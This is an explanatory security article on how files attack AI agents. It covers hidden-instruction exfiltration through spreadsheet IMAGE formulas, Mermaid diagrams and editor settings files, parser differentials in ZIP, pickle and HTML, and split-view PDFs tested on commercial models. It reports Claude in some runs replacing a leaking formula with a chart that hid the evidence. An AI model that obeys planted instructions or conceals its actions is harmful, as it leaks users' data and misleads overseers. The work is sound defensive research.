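PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes a leak through a formula that an AI assistant wrote. The finance company Ramp offers a spreadsheet with an assistant that can edit cells. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user with a confidential financial model open imported industry growth figures from an outside source. The imported sheet contained instructions in white text on a white background. When the user asked the assistant to compare the company with the industry, it collected figures from the financial model, added them to the URL of an image on PromptArmor's server, and inserted an IMAGE formula with that URL without asking the user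 for approval. The spreadsheet requested the image at once, and the figures appeared in the server's log.

PromptArmor reported the problem on 19 February 2026 and sent two reminders. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March and fixed the problem two days later. It blamed the slow reply on a change of reporting system.

Asking for approval does not help much if the request omits the formula. PromptArmor's *CellShock* describes nearly the same attack on a test version of Claude for Excel in November 2025. Claude asked for permission, but the request was labelled "Add visualization" and did not show the address. Excel's own warnings about outside connections did not appear because the user had created the workbook on the same computer. In some runs, Claude checked the cell before the picture had loaded, concluded that the formula had failed and replaced it with an ordinary chart, which hid the evidence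 that the data had already been sent.

Anthropic added a warning that shows the whole formula when the formula could contact an outside server. PromptArmor called this a good step but found that the warning did not always appear. It also found that Claude Opus 4.5, then the newer model, resisted the hidden instructions much better than the model it had first tested.

The code editor Cursor can draw diagrams in its chat window from text written in Mermaid, a diagram language. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54132* (2025) records that this text could include links to remote images, which Cursor fetched, so a diagram could send private data to an outside server. The entry adds that a malicious or mistaken model could cause the same leak. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3.

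In the Ramp and Claude cases, the leak happened while the assistant was still editing the workbook. Cleaning the file before the manager receives it would be too late to protect those figures, although it could prevent another request from the manager's computer. The spreadsheet program or the assistant therefore needs to block formulas that contact a server when they are created. Most useful formulas never contact a server, so a cleaner can permit ordinary functions such as SUM in a finished workbook and replace the rest with their last values. The manager can still change an assumption and see the total update, but live exchange rates will stop updating.

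### Notebooks

A notebook combines explanations, code and saved results in one file. Jupyter, the best-known notebook program, stores them as JSON, a plain text format for structured data. The saved results can include HTML and JavaScript, which interactive charts often use.

Opening a Jupyter notebook can run scripts in its saved output, so Jupyter treats a notebook from somebody else as untrusted and disables those scripts until the user marks it as trusted. The code cells run only when a person or program executes them. A reviewer agent checking the results will probably run every cell, which gives the notebook's author whatever access the agent has.

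For a manager who only wants to read the notebook, a static page with pictures of its charts is enough. The reviewer needs the code, so the reviewer's copy belongs in a sandbox with the sales archive's Python script.

### Settings and build files

Agents that write software leave another kind of text file in the project folder, which code editors, package installers and testing tools find by its name and location and load without further action by the user. Many of these files name a program to start. A type detector correctly identifies them as ordinary JSON or plain text, because only the tools that look for them treat them as anything else.

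Cursor had a flaw of this kind in 2025. One of its settings files lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. According to MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), the agent needed the user's approval to edit a sensitive settings file but not to create one. If the file did not exist yet, hidden instructions could make the agent create it with a harmful command inside.

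*When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, by the security researcher Ofir Abu (2025), reports that Cursor immediately ran any new command in the settings file. Cursor also saved the agent's suggested edits to disk before the user had accepted or rejected them, so a command ran even if the user rejected the edit. Abu's team posted a message in a public Slack channel, which Cursor's agent read through a Slack connection. The message led the agent to "improve" the settings file, and Cursor ran the team's harmless test command. The team reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor merged a fix the next day. Cursor lists 1.3.9 as the first safe version and rates the flaw's severity at 8.6.

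The command can also be in a file that belongs to another program. GCVE's *Roo Code allows Potential Remote Code Execution via .vscode/settings.json* (2025) describes how Roo Code, a coding agent, could change the settings of the editor VS Code if the user had allowed it to write files without asking. One setting names the program that checks PHP code for errors. An attacker who could send prompts to the agent could have it change that setting to a different command and then create a PHP file, which would make VS Code run the command. Roo Code's developers fixed this in version 3.22.6.

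Build files are designed to run commands. The Python installer pip can run a package's setup.py file while building it from source, and the testing tool pytest loads any file named conftest.py in the folders it tests. A reviewer agent that installs a project and runs its tests this way executes code from both files before it sees any results. The same folders may also contain plain-English instruction files for coding agents, which affect the model rather than the editor.

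An allowlist of extensions is especially weak here, because software projects are made up largely of files such as .json and .py. Rules about file names and locations are more useful. A receiver can refuse new files in the folders where editors keep their settings, or show a person each line that names a program and let preferences such as font size pass without review. VS Code asks whether the user trusts a folder when it first opens one, which is too early to cover a settings file that an agent writes later. Build files have to run, so they should run in a sandbox.

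### Pickle and model weights

Some files can run code when opened even though they hold what is essentially a list of numbers. Many developers have saved a neural network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, which can run code when loaded. An agent that trains a small forecasting model might well deliver the weights this way.

A pickle file is a series of instructions that Python's loader carries out to rebuild an object. Most put a number or a piece of text on a stack (a temporary pile of values), or combine values from the stack into lists and tables. Others make the loader find a function by name and call it with values from the stack. Pickle needs this ability because Python objects can be of any type, including types that programmers define, and rebuilding one often means calling the code that creates it.

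By default, Python's pickle loader doesn't check that the function a file names is meant for rebuilding an object, so a file can make it run a system command. The command runs while the file is loading, before a program can check that the finished object contains the right numbers. Python's documentation warns users to load only pickle files they trust.

Some tools search pickle files for dangerous function names before loading, although a scanner and a loader can interpret the same file differently. Restricting the loader itself is more direct. PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks, stores pickle data inside its weight files. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, its loader has by default allowed only a short list of functions and object types that weights require. Earlier versions offered the same restriction as an option, but PyTorch's developers later disclosed a flaw,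 CVE-2025-32434, that let a malicious file run code even with the option on.

Weights can be stored without pickle. The safetensors format, from the AI company Hugging Face, consists of a short description of each block of numbers followed by the numbers, with no instructions to call functions. Converting a file to safetensors preserves every weight and loses only custom Python objects stored alongside them. The converter usually has to load the original pickle file first, so conversion should run in a sandbox that holds no credentials.

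## When the checker and the consumer read the same file differently

A parser differential occurs when two parsers read the same bytes as different content. A polyglot file can cause one because it is valid in two formats, but a scanner and a loader can also read different content in a file that both correctly treat as a pickle. Parser differentials weaken any defence in which one program checks an artifact and another opens it, and most checks on an agent's output work this way.

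Let C(x) be the content that the checker's parser finds in a file x, and P(x) the content that the consumer's parser finds. The checker applies its rules to C(x), but any harm comes from the consumer acting on P(x), so the check is sound only if C(x) and P(x) agree on everything that matters for safety. For example, suppose a checker refuses all web pages with scripts. If it reads part of a page as a comment and the browser reads the same part as a script, the page passes and the script runs, even though the checker applied its rule correctly to C(x).

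The two parsers need to agree only on files that the checker lets through, because a refused file never reaches the consumer. A checker that refuses every doubtful file can therefore be safe even if it would have misread some of them. Agreement is harder when a file has several consumers. The reviewer agent and the manager, for example, might unpack the sales archive with different tools. If those tools find different files, a checker that relies on a single reading will be wrong for at least one of them.

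### How parsers come to disagree

In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith trace a selection of known cases to their causes, some of which were ordinary programming mistakes. For example, Android used one parser to verify an app's APK file, a kind of ZIP archive, and another to extract it. The verifying parser could misread a very large length as a negative number, which made it look for the app's code in the wrong place. An attacker could use this to make Android verify harmless code and install something else.

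Other parsers ended the same text at different points. In 2003, the part of Internet Explorer that displayed a web address stopped reading at a special character, while the part that fetched the page read the whole address, so a user could see the name of a trusted site while visiting a malicious one. Dan Kaminsky and colleagues later found the same weakness in the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An issuing authority could read the name in a certificate as the attacker's own domain while a browser read it as a bank's.

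Each format nested inside another adds a layer that two parsers can interpret differently. The video-call program Zoom sent chat messages as XML, which its server read and passed on to the recipient's program. In 2022 a researcher found that an invalid character could make the server read one XML message where the recipient's program read two, only because their parsers decoded characters differently. An attacker could use this to slip an extra message past the server. An ordinary Word document has at least as many layers, since it is a ZIP archive of XML files made of encoded characters.

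In some of these cases, both parsers accepted invalid input. In 2020, for example, Apple's iOS had several XML parsers that all accepted a malformed comment but ended it at different points. Because iOS stores apps' permissions in XML, an attacker could exploit the difference. A checker that rejected all invalid input would have stopped this attack and the one on Zoom.

Refusing invalid input is not enough when the specification is ambiguous, because two parsers can both comply with it and still disagree. This can happen with JSON, which both A2A and MCP use for their messages. The JSON standard recommends but does not require that each name in an object appear only once. If a message gives two values for "amount", some programs keep the last one, some keep the first and others report an error. An approval agent and a payment system could therefore read different amounts in the same message,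 even though both comply with the standard.

### Language-theoretic security

Language-theoretic security (LangSec) is a school of computer security that traces many vulnerabilities to how programs handle input. It treats the inputs a program accepts as a formal language, a set of strings that a grammar can define. Its main rule is that a program should check the whole input against that grammar before acting on any of it. In practice, many programs alternate between checking input and acting on it, which makes it hard to establish exactly what they accept.

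A second recommendation is to keep formats simple, based on a result in computer science. Ensuring that two parsers never disagree requires showing, at least, that they accept the same inputs. A general procedure can check this for deterministic context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures, such as brackets within brackets, that a parser can process in one pass without guessing. Ali and Smith note that computer scientists settled this only in 1997. For context-free grammars in general, no procedure can correctly determine for every pair whether they describe the same language.

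This limit rules out a method that works for every pair of grammars, but people can still prove that two particular parsers are equivalent, or find an input on which they differ. Keeping to simple grammars doesn't remove every differential, because two parsers can accept exactly the same files and build different content from them. This happens when one JSON program keeps the first value of a repeated key and another keeps the last. Designers therefore need to define what each input means as well as which inputs are valid.

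Sassaman and colleagues proposed keeping input languages within the decidable class. They also suggested a practical test that works outside it, which is to give two parsers the same input and compare the structures they build. A difference shows that the parsers disagree, but finding none doesn't prove that they always agree.

LangSec's main practical weakness is that the formats people already use are complex. ZIP and PDF files, for example, contain numbers that give the positions where other parts of the file begin. Many standard parser generators cannot express this, because an ordinary grammar describes which symbols may follow which. Simplifying Excel workbooks or PDFs would break the programs that read them.

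LangSec's advocates reply that developers can write one precise grammar for a format and generate parsers from it, so that several applications share the same definition. Researchers have extended grammars to cover positions within a file and used them to describe ZIP archives, GIF images and Windows programs, but only part of PDF. A receiver can also define a small, regular subset of an old format and refuse everything else. This is realistic for agents because a reporting agent needs very few PDF features. Generated parsers do less for the manager at the other end, whose PDF reader will still use its own parser. The argument is therefore strongest for formats that people are still designing, including the messages that agents exchange.

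### The two lists inside a ZIP archive

A ZIP archive describes its contents in more than one place. A header next to each file's data gives the file's name and size. An index at the end of the archive, called the central directory, lists the files again and records where each one starts. In a normal archive the two descriptions match, so it doesn't matter which one a program reads first.

A ZIP archive's index can conflict with the files stored in the archive. Larson (2025) explains in *Slippery ZIPs and Sticky Tar-Pits* that a program can add a new version of a file without removing the old one, or delete a file by removing only its index entry. These features date from a time when people split large archives across several floppy disks. Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, describes an archive as more like a series of instructions to a file system than a bundle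 of files. Programs that carry out these instructions differently end up with different files.

Suppose the index of the sales archive lists a single harmless report, but the archive also contains a second file that the index omits. A program that relies on the index unpacks only the report. A program that reads the archive from the beginning, using the header next to each file, can find both. Neither program is obviously wrong, because the specification doesn't settle every such conflict. If the scanner uses the index and the consumer doesn't, the scanner never examines the second file.

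Some conflicts arise when two legitimate features are combined. A self-extracting archive, for example, is a ZIP archive attached to the end of a program, so software must read it backwards from the end without knowing how much other data comes first. ZIP64, an extension for very large archives, includes a record that gives a position measured from the start of the file. Larson found that one combination of features makes a ZIP64 archive impossible to read accurately when other data precedes it. Python's ZIP module now rejects that combination.

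Python packages often come as "wheels", which are ZIP archives. Until a fix in 2025, the Python installer uv unpacked certain archives differently from PyPI, pip and Python's own ZIP module. A malware scanner built on that module could have missed files that an agent then installed with uv.

### ZipDiff

*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how common such disagreements are. It introduces ZipDiff, a tool that generates large numbers of unusual ZIP files, gives each one to many parsers and compares what they unpack. This technique, called differential fuzzing, suits a format with an imprecise specification because nobody has to decide which parser is right. The study tested 50 parsers written in 19 programming languages.

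You et al. sorted the disagreements into 14 types, ten of them previously unknown, and made sample files for each. Of the 1,225 possible pairs among the fifty parsers, 1,221 (99.7%) disagreed about at least one type of sample. The samples were deliberately strange, and many of the pairs would never work together as checker and consumer, so this does not mean that ordinary archives are unreliable. But a company that picks its scanner and its unpacking tool separately should assume that the two would read at least one archive differently.

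The study's five practical attacks are stronger evidence of danger than its count of pairs. One got past secure email gateways, which scan attachments before delivery. Others changed the apparent content of office documents, impersonated VS Code extensions, and altered signed Java archives without failing the signature check in Spring Boot, a widely used Java application framework. The email providers Gmail, Coremail and Zoho paid the researchers rewards for reporting the problems.

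The attack on office documents is probably the most relevant to agents that review each other's work. A reviewer agent usually reads a Word document through a programming library, while the manager opens it in Word or another office program. If the library and the office program unpack the document differently, the reviewer could approve one set of figures while the manager sees another, even if the file contains no malicious code.

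The study led to three official vulnerability records, and the developers responded in different ways. According to Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2024), the Go programming language's ZIP package treated certain invalid archives differently from most other software, and it now rejects them. The free office suite LibreOffice could not just reject damaged files, because its repair mode exists to recover them. An attacker could make a document whose displayed signature status did not apply to the repaired version. LibreOffice kept the repair mode tolerant, but now treats every signature as invalid in it. This is a sensible compromise for software that must open imperfect files, because users can still get the document without being misled about who signed it.

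The Spring Boot flaw affected applications with their own code for checking signatures on Java archives inside other archives. Spring (2024) warned that content could appear to come from one signer when another had signed it. As with the Dalí attack, a mathematically valid signature did not show which content the signer had approved.

### Zombie ZIP and the importance of the consumer

Zombie ZIP, a technique that the researcher Christopher Aziz reported in 2026, shows why counting the scanners that were fooled isn't enough to judge a differential. Each file in a ZIP archive has a label stating how it was compressed. In a Zombie ZIP the label is false, so a scanner that relies on it reads compressed data as if it were uncompressed, finds only meaningless bytes and doesn't recognise the malware.

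News reports gave the share of scanners that missed the file as 95% or 98%, based on different counts. Tom's Hardware found that 60 of 63 scanners (95%) missed it six days after the disclosure. VPN Central's *Zombie ZIP can help malware hide inside ZIP files* gives the researcher's own comparison, in which one of 66 scanners caught the malformed archive (98% missed it) and 55 of 67 caught an ordinary ZIP. The malformed label therefore reduced detection from 82% to less than 2%, which is more informative than either headline figure.

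CERT/CC, which publishes notes on software vulnerabilities, gives no percentage of its own but confirms that ClamAV cannot scan such a file. On 24 March 2026 it stopped classifying Zombie ZIP as a vulnerability. It had first believed that the normal Windows and Linux unpacking tools would recover the malware, but further tests showed that 7-Zip, unzip and Python's ZIP module, among others, fail with an error on the file. To recover the contents, an attacker needs a special program on the victim's computer that ignores the false label. CERT/CC now describes the technique as a way of hiding data, although it still suggests that antivirus makers alert customers to malformed archives.

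The scanner misreads the file but the ordinary consumer refuses it, so the misreading alone does no harm. The decision to withdraw the classification seems right for a person who double-clicks an archive, but an AI agent with a code interpreter might behave differently. If the normal tool reports a damaged archive, the agent could write a few lines of code to recover the contents and finish its task, and that code would be the special program the attack requires. Telling the agent to report damaged archives instead of repairing them would help, and so would a gateway that refuses any archive a standard tool can't unpack.

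### Scanners and loaders for pickle files

Pickle has no official specification. Python comes with three programs that parse it, and their behaviour is the closest thing to a definition. Two of them are loaders, one written in Python and a faster one in C. The third, pickletools, lists the instructions in a file without carrying them out. A scanner cannot safely load the file it is checking, so it deliberately uses a different parser from the loader.

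Applegate and Kellas (2026), in *PICKLEFUZZER*, tested whether the three programs agree. Their tool generates random valid pickle files and gives each one to all three. It records a discrepancy if some report an error and others don't, or if the two loaders produce different data in memory. A week-long run produced more than 42 million files on which the programs disagreed over errors, but most were repeats of the same few problems. Removing duplicates left 13 distinct discrepancies, all found in the first six minutes. A shorter run with larger files added one more.

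Four of the 14 discrepancies can defeat scanners, because in each case pickletools reports an error on a file that at least one loader accepts. To demonstrate this, Applegate and Kellas used one to make a malicious file that ran system commands when loaded. Picklescan, a scanner that uses pickletools, raised no alert in its summary. All the public scanners they know of use pickletools, including those on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026. Python's developers have fixed three of the four, and the other was still open when the paper appeared.

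The scanner's response to an error matters as much as the discrepancy. All four attacks rely on the scanner treating a file it could not read as safe. A scanner that refused every file on which pickletools failed would block them, but it would also refuse a few harmless files that load normally. Attackers had already discovered this weakness, and researchers have found malicious models on Hugging Face that cause an error in the scanner but still run when loaded.

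Refusing unreadable files would not help if pickletools read a file without error but misinterpreted it. PickleFuzzer could not find such a case, because it compares the contents of memory only between the two loaders, and pickletools doesn't build the finished object. PickleFuzzer also generates only valid files and leaves out very large ones to save memory. PickleFuzzer and a researcher who studied the code by hand for about 60 hours each found four discrepancies that the other missed.

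### Cleaning HTML for a browser

This problem is particularly difficult for HTML sanitisers. A sanitiser such as DOMPurify parses the HTML to remove its active content, and the browser then parses the result again. Browsers repair faulty HTML by moving or closing elements according to intricate rules. If a sanitiser on a server repairs the same fault differently, it can classify content as harmless text when the browser will treat it as a script.

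HTML that a sanitiser has parsed, cleaned and saved as text can still be unsafe, because some structures change when a browser parses the text again. The browser applies its repairs a second time, and the result depends on where in the page the text goes. Attacks that exploit this behaviour are called mutation cross-site scripting. Security researchers have repeatedly used them against widely used sanitisers, including some that ran inside the browser and used its own parser.

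Browser makers have responded by developing a built-in function, setHTML, that parses the HTML, removes the dangerous parts and places the resulting elements directly in the page. The browser parses the HTML only once, so no separate parser can interpret it differently. The function protects only content that a web page inserts with it, so it doesn't help with a saved HTML report that the manager opens from a folder. For that report, a small allowlist of elements with simple nesting leaves the browser much less to repair.

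### Removing the disagreement

#### Refusing ambiguous files

Refusing ambiguous files is usually the simplest remedy, and the number of projects affected is easy to measure. PyPI measured this before it began rejecting ambiguous ZIP archives in 2025. According to Larson, PyPI's developers downloaded the 15,000 most popular projects, of which 13,468 published ZIP archives. Only eight had a problem. Two had duplicate files, and six had contents that did not match RECORD, the list of files in each wheel. PyPI went ahead because so few projects were affected.

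PyPI rejects archives that different programs could read differently, but at first it only sent warnings about errors in RECORD, the list of a package's contents, because these were less of a security issue. The standard had always required installers to compare a package's contents with that list, but Larson reports that no popular installer did, so the list gave their users no protection.

The low failure rate is probably largely because developers make wheels with a few standard tools. Agents also tend to create archives with standard libraries, so a strict rule should refuse few of their files, and an agent can remake any that are refused. The rule would cause more trouble with documents that customers send in from many old programs. The ZIP parser with the fewest disagreements in the ZipDiff study achieves this by refusing many unusual archives, which Larson notes makes it somewhat less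 compatible.

Larson recommends placing the check at a central repository, since the many separate tools in a software community can't all change at once. A company can do the same with a gateway that every agent's files must pass through. The gateway must also limit how much it unpacks. A 10-megabyte "ZIP bomb" can expand to hundreds of terabytes, because its index can point to the same data many times. PyPI refuses archives that would expand more than fiftyfold.

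An archive specifies where each of its files will go, and it can name a location outside the folder where the user unpacks it and so overwrite other files. Python introduced filters to prevent this, and the strictest became the default for tar archives in version 3.14. In 2025 researchers found ways around the filters, including a critical flaw that let an archive write files elsewhere on the computer. Here the filter is the checker and the operating system is the consumer, and they have to interpret the same path in the same way.

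#### Using one parser for both jobs

If the checker and the consumer use the same parser, C(x) and P(x) are the same by construction. PyTorch's restricted loader works this way. It checks each function that a pickle file names before calling it, so no separate scanner has to predict what the loader will do. The check can still have errors, and PyTorch's developers have disclosed a flaw in the loader, but an attacker can't get past it simply by finding a disagreement between two programs.

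Two programs that share a parser can still read a file differently if they use different versions or settings. It is safer to parse the file once and pass on the result. For example, a gateway can unpack the sales archive and give the scanner and the reviewer agent the same unpacked files, so that neither handles the archive. This remedy works best between programs that one organisation controls. A company cannot easily build its checker from the parser inside Excel or a manager's PDF reader, and any bug in a shared parser endangers both the checker and the consumer.

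#### Delivering a newly written file

The third remedy is CDR, in which the checker replaces x with a newly written file y. The consumer must read y as the checker intended, but the two need not interpret x the same way. This is much easier to achieve, because the checker controls how y is written and can avoid every unusual feature of the format. For example, a new ZIP archive can have one header and one matching index entry for each file, with no extra data before, between or after them.

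The HTML attacks show that the condition can still fail if the format is complicated enough for a newly written file to change when the consumer parses it. Writing a new archive also leaves the files inside it unchanged. To clean a Word document within the archive, the gateway has to open and rewrite that document too.

Any signature over the original bytes stops verifying once the gateway has written a new archive. The Go programming language avoids this problem for its packages with a checksum that covers the names and contents of the unpacked files and ignores their order, dates and compression, so repacking doesn't change it. Larson points out that such a checksum doesn't help with an archive that unpacks differently in different programs. It is therefore more useful for the gateway's new archive than for the one the agent delivered.

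## Documents that show people one thing and language models another

A person reading a PDF report sees the page that a PDF reader draws, while a language model usually works from text that a separate program, an extractor, has pulled out of the file. In a split-view document, the visible page and the extracted text have different content. This is a parser differential in which a person reads one of the two versions. The file needs no script, macro or forged label, so it can pass every check on its type and its active content.

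### Why a PDF has two readings

A PDF page is a list of drawing instructions. Each one specifies a character code, a position and a font, and the font supplies the shape, or glyph, for that code. So a PDF reader can draw the page without working out which letters the shapes represent.

Extracting the text is a separate job, because the software has to turn each code into a letter. A font can include a table for this. If the table is missing, the extractor tries to infer the letters from the font's glyph names, and if that fails it may treat the codes themselves as characters. Extractors handle these cases differently.

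PDF deliberately separates the drawn page from the extracted text. The letter table lets people search and copy text in unusual fonts, and a related feature lets an author supply replacement text for screen readers, which read documents aloud to blind people. But the PDF standard, ISO 32000, does not require the extracted text to match the drawn page. Liu and Ming (2026) point out in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that PDF existed before people fed documents to language models, and that today's services still don't enforce a match.

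### Four families of split-view PDF

Liu and Ming looked for places where the PDF standard, or the tolerance of ordinary software, lets a document show people one thing and language models another. They gave a language model a machine-readable version of the standard and used it to suggest where programs might reasonably behave differently. They then generated test files for 532 groups of variations and ran them through several PDF programs. In 72 groups, the programs extracted different text. Many of these differences had the same cause, and the final list contains 25 distinct "extraction gaps" in four families.

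Semantic overrides, a category of three gaps, use the features that specify what a piece of text means. A font's table can map a glyph to a different letter from the one it depicts, or the replacement text meant for screen readers can contradict the words on the page. In one of the study's illustrations, the page shows "SAFE" but some extractors return "FRAUD".

The best-known family of gaps is hidden semantic injection, which has 11. The file contains text that isn't visible in a PDF reader, for example because it is white on white, lies outside the edge of the page, sits under a picture or belongs to a layer that is switched off. Many extractors collect this text without checking whether it is visible.

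In a reading-order split, all the words are visible, but a person and a language model read them in different orders. A PDF can list its drawing instructions in any order because each one has its own position on the page. If a sales table has regions in one column and figures in the next, an extractor that follows the order in the file may list all the regions and then all the figures, or attach a figure to the wrong region.

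The remaining eight gaps come from font-decoding splits, where the file leaves out some of the information that describes a font. PDF readers usually still draw the right shapes, but extractors fill in the missing information differently. One test page displays "ABC", but some extractors return "CAB". Other files in this family produce stray Chinese characters, an error or nothing.

Semantic overrides, reading-order splits and font-decoding splits make up 14 of the 25 gaps, and none of them needs hidden text. A filter that removes invisible text has nothing to remove from these files, because a person can see every word in them.

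### When a difference matters

Extracted text never matches a page perfectly, but most differences, such as a lost line break, are harmless. Liu and Ming therefore call an extraction faithful if it meets two conditions. Soundness means that the extracted text contains no material claim that the visible page lacks or contradicts. Completeness means that it omits nothing from the page that would change the result of the task. A claim is material if adding, removing or contradicting it would change the correct summary or answer.

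An invented certification in the extracted text would break soundness, and a missing safety limit would break completeness. These conditions depend on the task, so a checker cannot always apply them without knowing what the agent will do with the document. For instance, losing a footer may not matter for a summary, but could matter a great deal if the footer contains the payment terms.

### What the tests found

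Liu and Ming first tested the 25 gaps on 16 PDF programs, ten of which both draw pages and extract text. Every gap worked on at least one program, and every program was open to several. For the ten, they compared each program's drawn page with its own extracted text. Adobe Acrobat was open to the fewest gaps, 9, and Google's PDFium to the most, 22. Using one program for both jobs therefore does not solve the problem here, although it removes many other parser differentials.

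They then tested seven commercial AI services in March 2026, using the models GPT-5.4, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.2, Kimi K2.6, Qwen-Long and GLM-5.1. Each test file was a one-page document, such as a short news story or a form with a reference code. The prompts were ordinary requests for a summary or an answer, and the planted text contained false claims or answers but no instructions to the model. An attack succeeded if the model reported the planted content as part of the document. A warning about hidden text did not count as a success.

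Every service was vulnerable to some of the gaps, from 12 of the 25 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. A gap counted if it worked in even one of ten attempts, but 161 of the 169 successful pairings of a gap and a service, counting summaries and questions separately, worked in at least eight.

The control runs are the strongest part of the design. Liu and Ming edited every file to remove the gap between what people see and what models read, kept the visible page and the prompt the same, and ran the tests 1,260 times. No model produced the false claim or answer in any of these runs, so the errors in the other runs came from the files rather than from the models' own invention.

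The number of gaps that worked varied widely with the route to the model. The table gives the number, out of 25, for each company's programming interface (API), a cloud provider that resells the same model, and the company's web chat.

| Model | Company's API | Cloud provider | Web chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) | 19 |
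| Grok 4.2 | 17 | not tested | 18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | not tested | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | not tested | 0 |

The model's name is a poor guide to the risk because the software that passes documents to the model determines what text it receives. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, for example, differ considerably in ability but were open to the same 15 gaps. GPT-5.5 was open to 18, three fewer than GPT-5.4, and the three that disappeared all involved text hidden by its position or size. Running a model on one's own computer does not avoid the problem, as the desktop programs Ollama and LM Studio passed on the wrong text for 16 and 17 gaps respectively.

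### Newer models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5, and nobody seems to have repeated the PDF test on them. The companies' documentation suggests that their models still receive both a PDF's extracted text and an image of each page. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, its API includes the text whatever level of image detail the developer chooses. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes the same combination of text and images, as does Google's *Document understanding* for Gemini 3. According to Google's *Media resolution*, the low, medium and high settings for PDFs include the file's own text for Gemini 4 as well.

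A model that has both versions could in principle notice when they conflict. The documentation gives no rule for what the model should do then, and in the March tests, models usually accepted the extracted version as ordinary evidence.

The closest thing to a retest is *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026), which tested four chat assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot) and four coding agents on Office files in October 2026. Its main example is a budget whose total appears as $1,000 in Excel because an ordinary number format displays the cell's value, 1,000,000, in thousands. A person approves $1,000, while most extractors return 1,000,000. Another test used a slide on which "Contractor indemnifies Client" is split across three text boxes. Some extractors read the boxes in the opposite order, which makes the client liable instead.

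Each of the eight systems was misled by at least one of Li's five attacks, and Gemini was misled by all five in every trial. The number-format attack worked on each of the four chat assistants ten times out of ten. Among the coding agents, which can choose their own tools for reading a file, the attacks succeeded in 22% of trials with Google's Antigravity, 24% with Claude Code, 82% with OpenAI's Codex and 86% with GitHub Copilot CLI. Being able to choose tools can help, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent reads the file correctly.

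OpenAI's API reads Word and PowerPoint files as text only, and Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* states the same for documents other than PDFs in Claude's chat. The model therefore can't compare the text of these files with an image of the page, as it can with a PDF.

These differences also arise by accident. Li examined 917 real spreadsheets and found that 7% displayed a value materially different from the stored one, usually because of a scaling format like the one in the budget. The analyst agent could easily produce such a sheet under the heading "thousands of dollars", and a model that read the stored figure would then overstate sales a thousandfold.

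### Filters for hidden text

Some extractors are designed to drop text that a person couldn't see. OpenDataLoader, the only one in Liu and Ming's study advertised as having such filters, blocked near-zero-size text, zero-height text and text in a disabled layer, but it still returned white text, transparent text and text outside the page. The file-reading service behind Kimi K2.6 removed most hidden paragraphs, but it often kept a few hidden characters added to a visible answer, so a reference code could gain an extra ending that a person reading the document wouldn't see.

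Other filters look for suspicious instructions in the extracted text, which no longer shows whether a reader could see them. An extractor turns white text and black text into the same plain characters, so converting a PDF to text keeps the planted content but loses the evidence that it was hidden. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) measured the effect on 29,322 generated PDFs, a third of which contained hidden instructions. PromptGuard, a detector from Meta that had only the extracted text, found 25% of the altered files in the test set. A detector that also used the PDF's structure missed only 2 of the 973 altered files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 clean files, about 4%.

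That detector did much worse on some hiding methods it wasn't trained on. For messages hidden in acrostics, it scored the altered file higher than its clean version in only 42% of pairs, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The clean files were all synthetic single pages from 14 templates, so the 4% false-alarm rate may not hold for a company's real documents.

*PhantomLint* (2025) compares the extracted text with what optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads letters from an image, finds on the drawn page, but only for passages that look like a prompt to a language model. This avoids false alarms from, for example, a research article that openly quotes such prompts. However, a tool limited to instructions would not examine a false sales figure, or "FRAUD" in place of "SAFE", because neither looks like a prompt.

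### A scanner for suspicious structure

Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that looks for the structures behind the 25 gaps, regardless of what the text says. On academic papers, it averaged less than 0.3 seconds per file, compared with more than 20 seconds for rendering every page and reading it with OCR.

A test of the scanner on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers measured how often it flagged ordinary documents. The scanner distinguishes between any finding and a high-confidence finding, in which the flagged structure directly changes the extracted text or closely matches a known gap.

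| Share of files flagged | Font decoding | Reading order | Hidden injection | Semantic override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web PDFs, any finding | 0.24% | 1.53% | 0.48% | 0.46% |
| Web PDFs, high confidence | 0.24% | 0% | 0.28% | 0.46% |
| Academic papers, any finding | 6.81% | 3.08% | 0.11% | 0.02% |
| Academic papers, high confidence | 6.81% | 0% | 0.04% | 0.02% |

High-confidence findings occur in at most about 1% of web PDFs, few enough that a company could probably check them by a slower method. The rate for academic papers is much higher because the typesetting software that many researchers use often omits the table of letters from its fonts. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of the font findings by hand, and all were harmless.

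It is much less clear how many attacks the scanner would miss. Its rules detect all 25 test files, but its developers wrote the rules for those files. It flagged five of seven samples from an unrelated toolkit, and the two it missed used methods outside the study's scope. The conference reviewers also worried that the rules are rigid, so a user cannot accept more missed attacks to get fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

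As with ambiguous ZIP archives, a rigid rule causes fewer problems for files from a company's own agents than for customers' documents. When a check flags a customer's document, it is better to compare what a person sees with what the model reads.

### Reading the drawn page

The most direct defence is to render each page as an image and have the model, or an OCR program, read only the image, so text that exists only in the extracted version never reaches the model. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested fonts with altered letter tables on six platforms. Most systems that relied on text extraction returned the wrong text, while those based on OCR were robust. They recommend reading the rendered page wherever security matters.

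None of the 25 gaps worked on Gemini's web chat when the file had one page, which suggests that the service was reading pages as images. Liu and Ming then added harmless pages in front of the planted one. None of the gaps worked at 40 or 80 pages either, but 21 worked at 120 pages, including all the semantic overrides and all the hidden text. Liu and Ming suspect that the service had switched to text extraction to save money, since the cost of processing images grows with every page. The user had no indication of a change.

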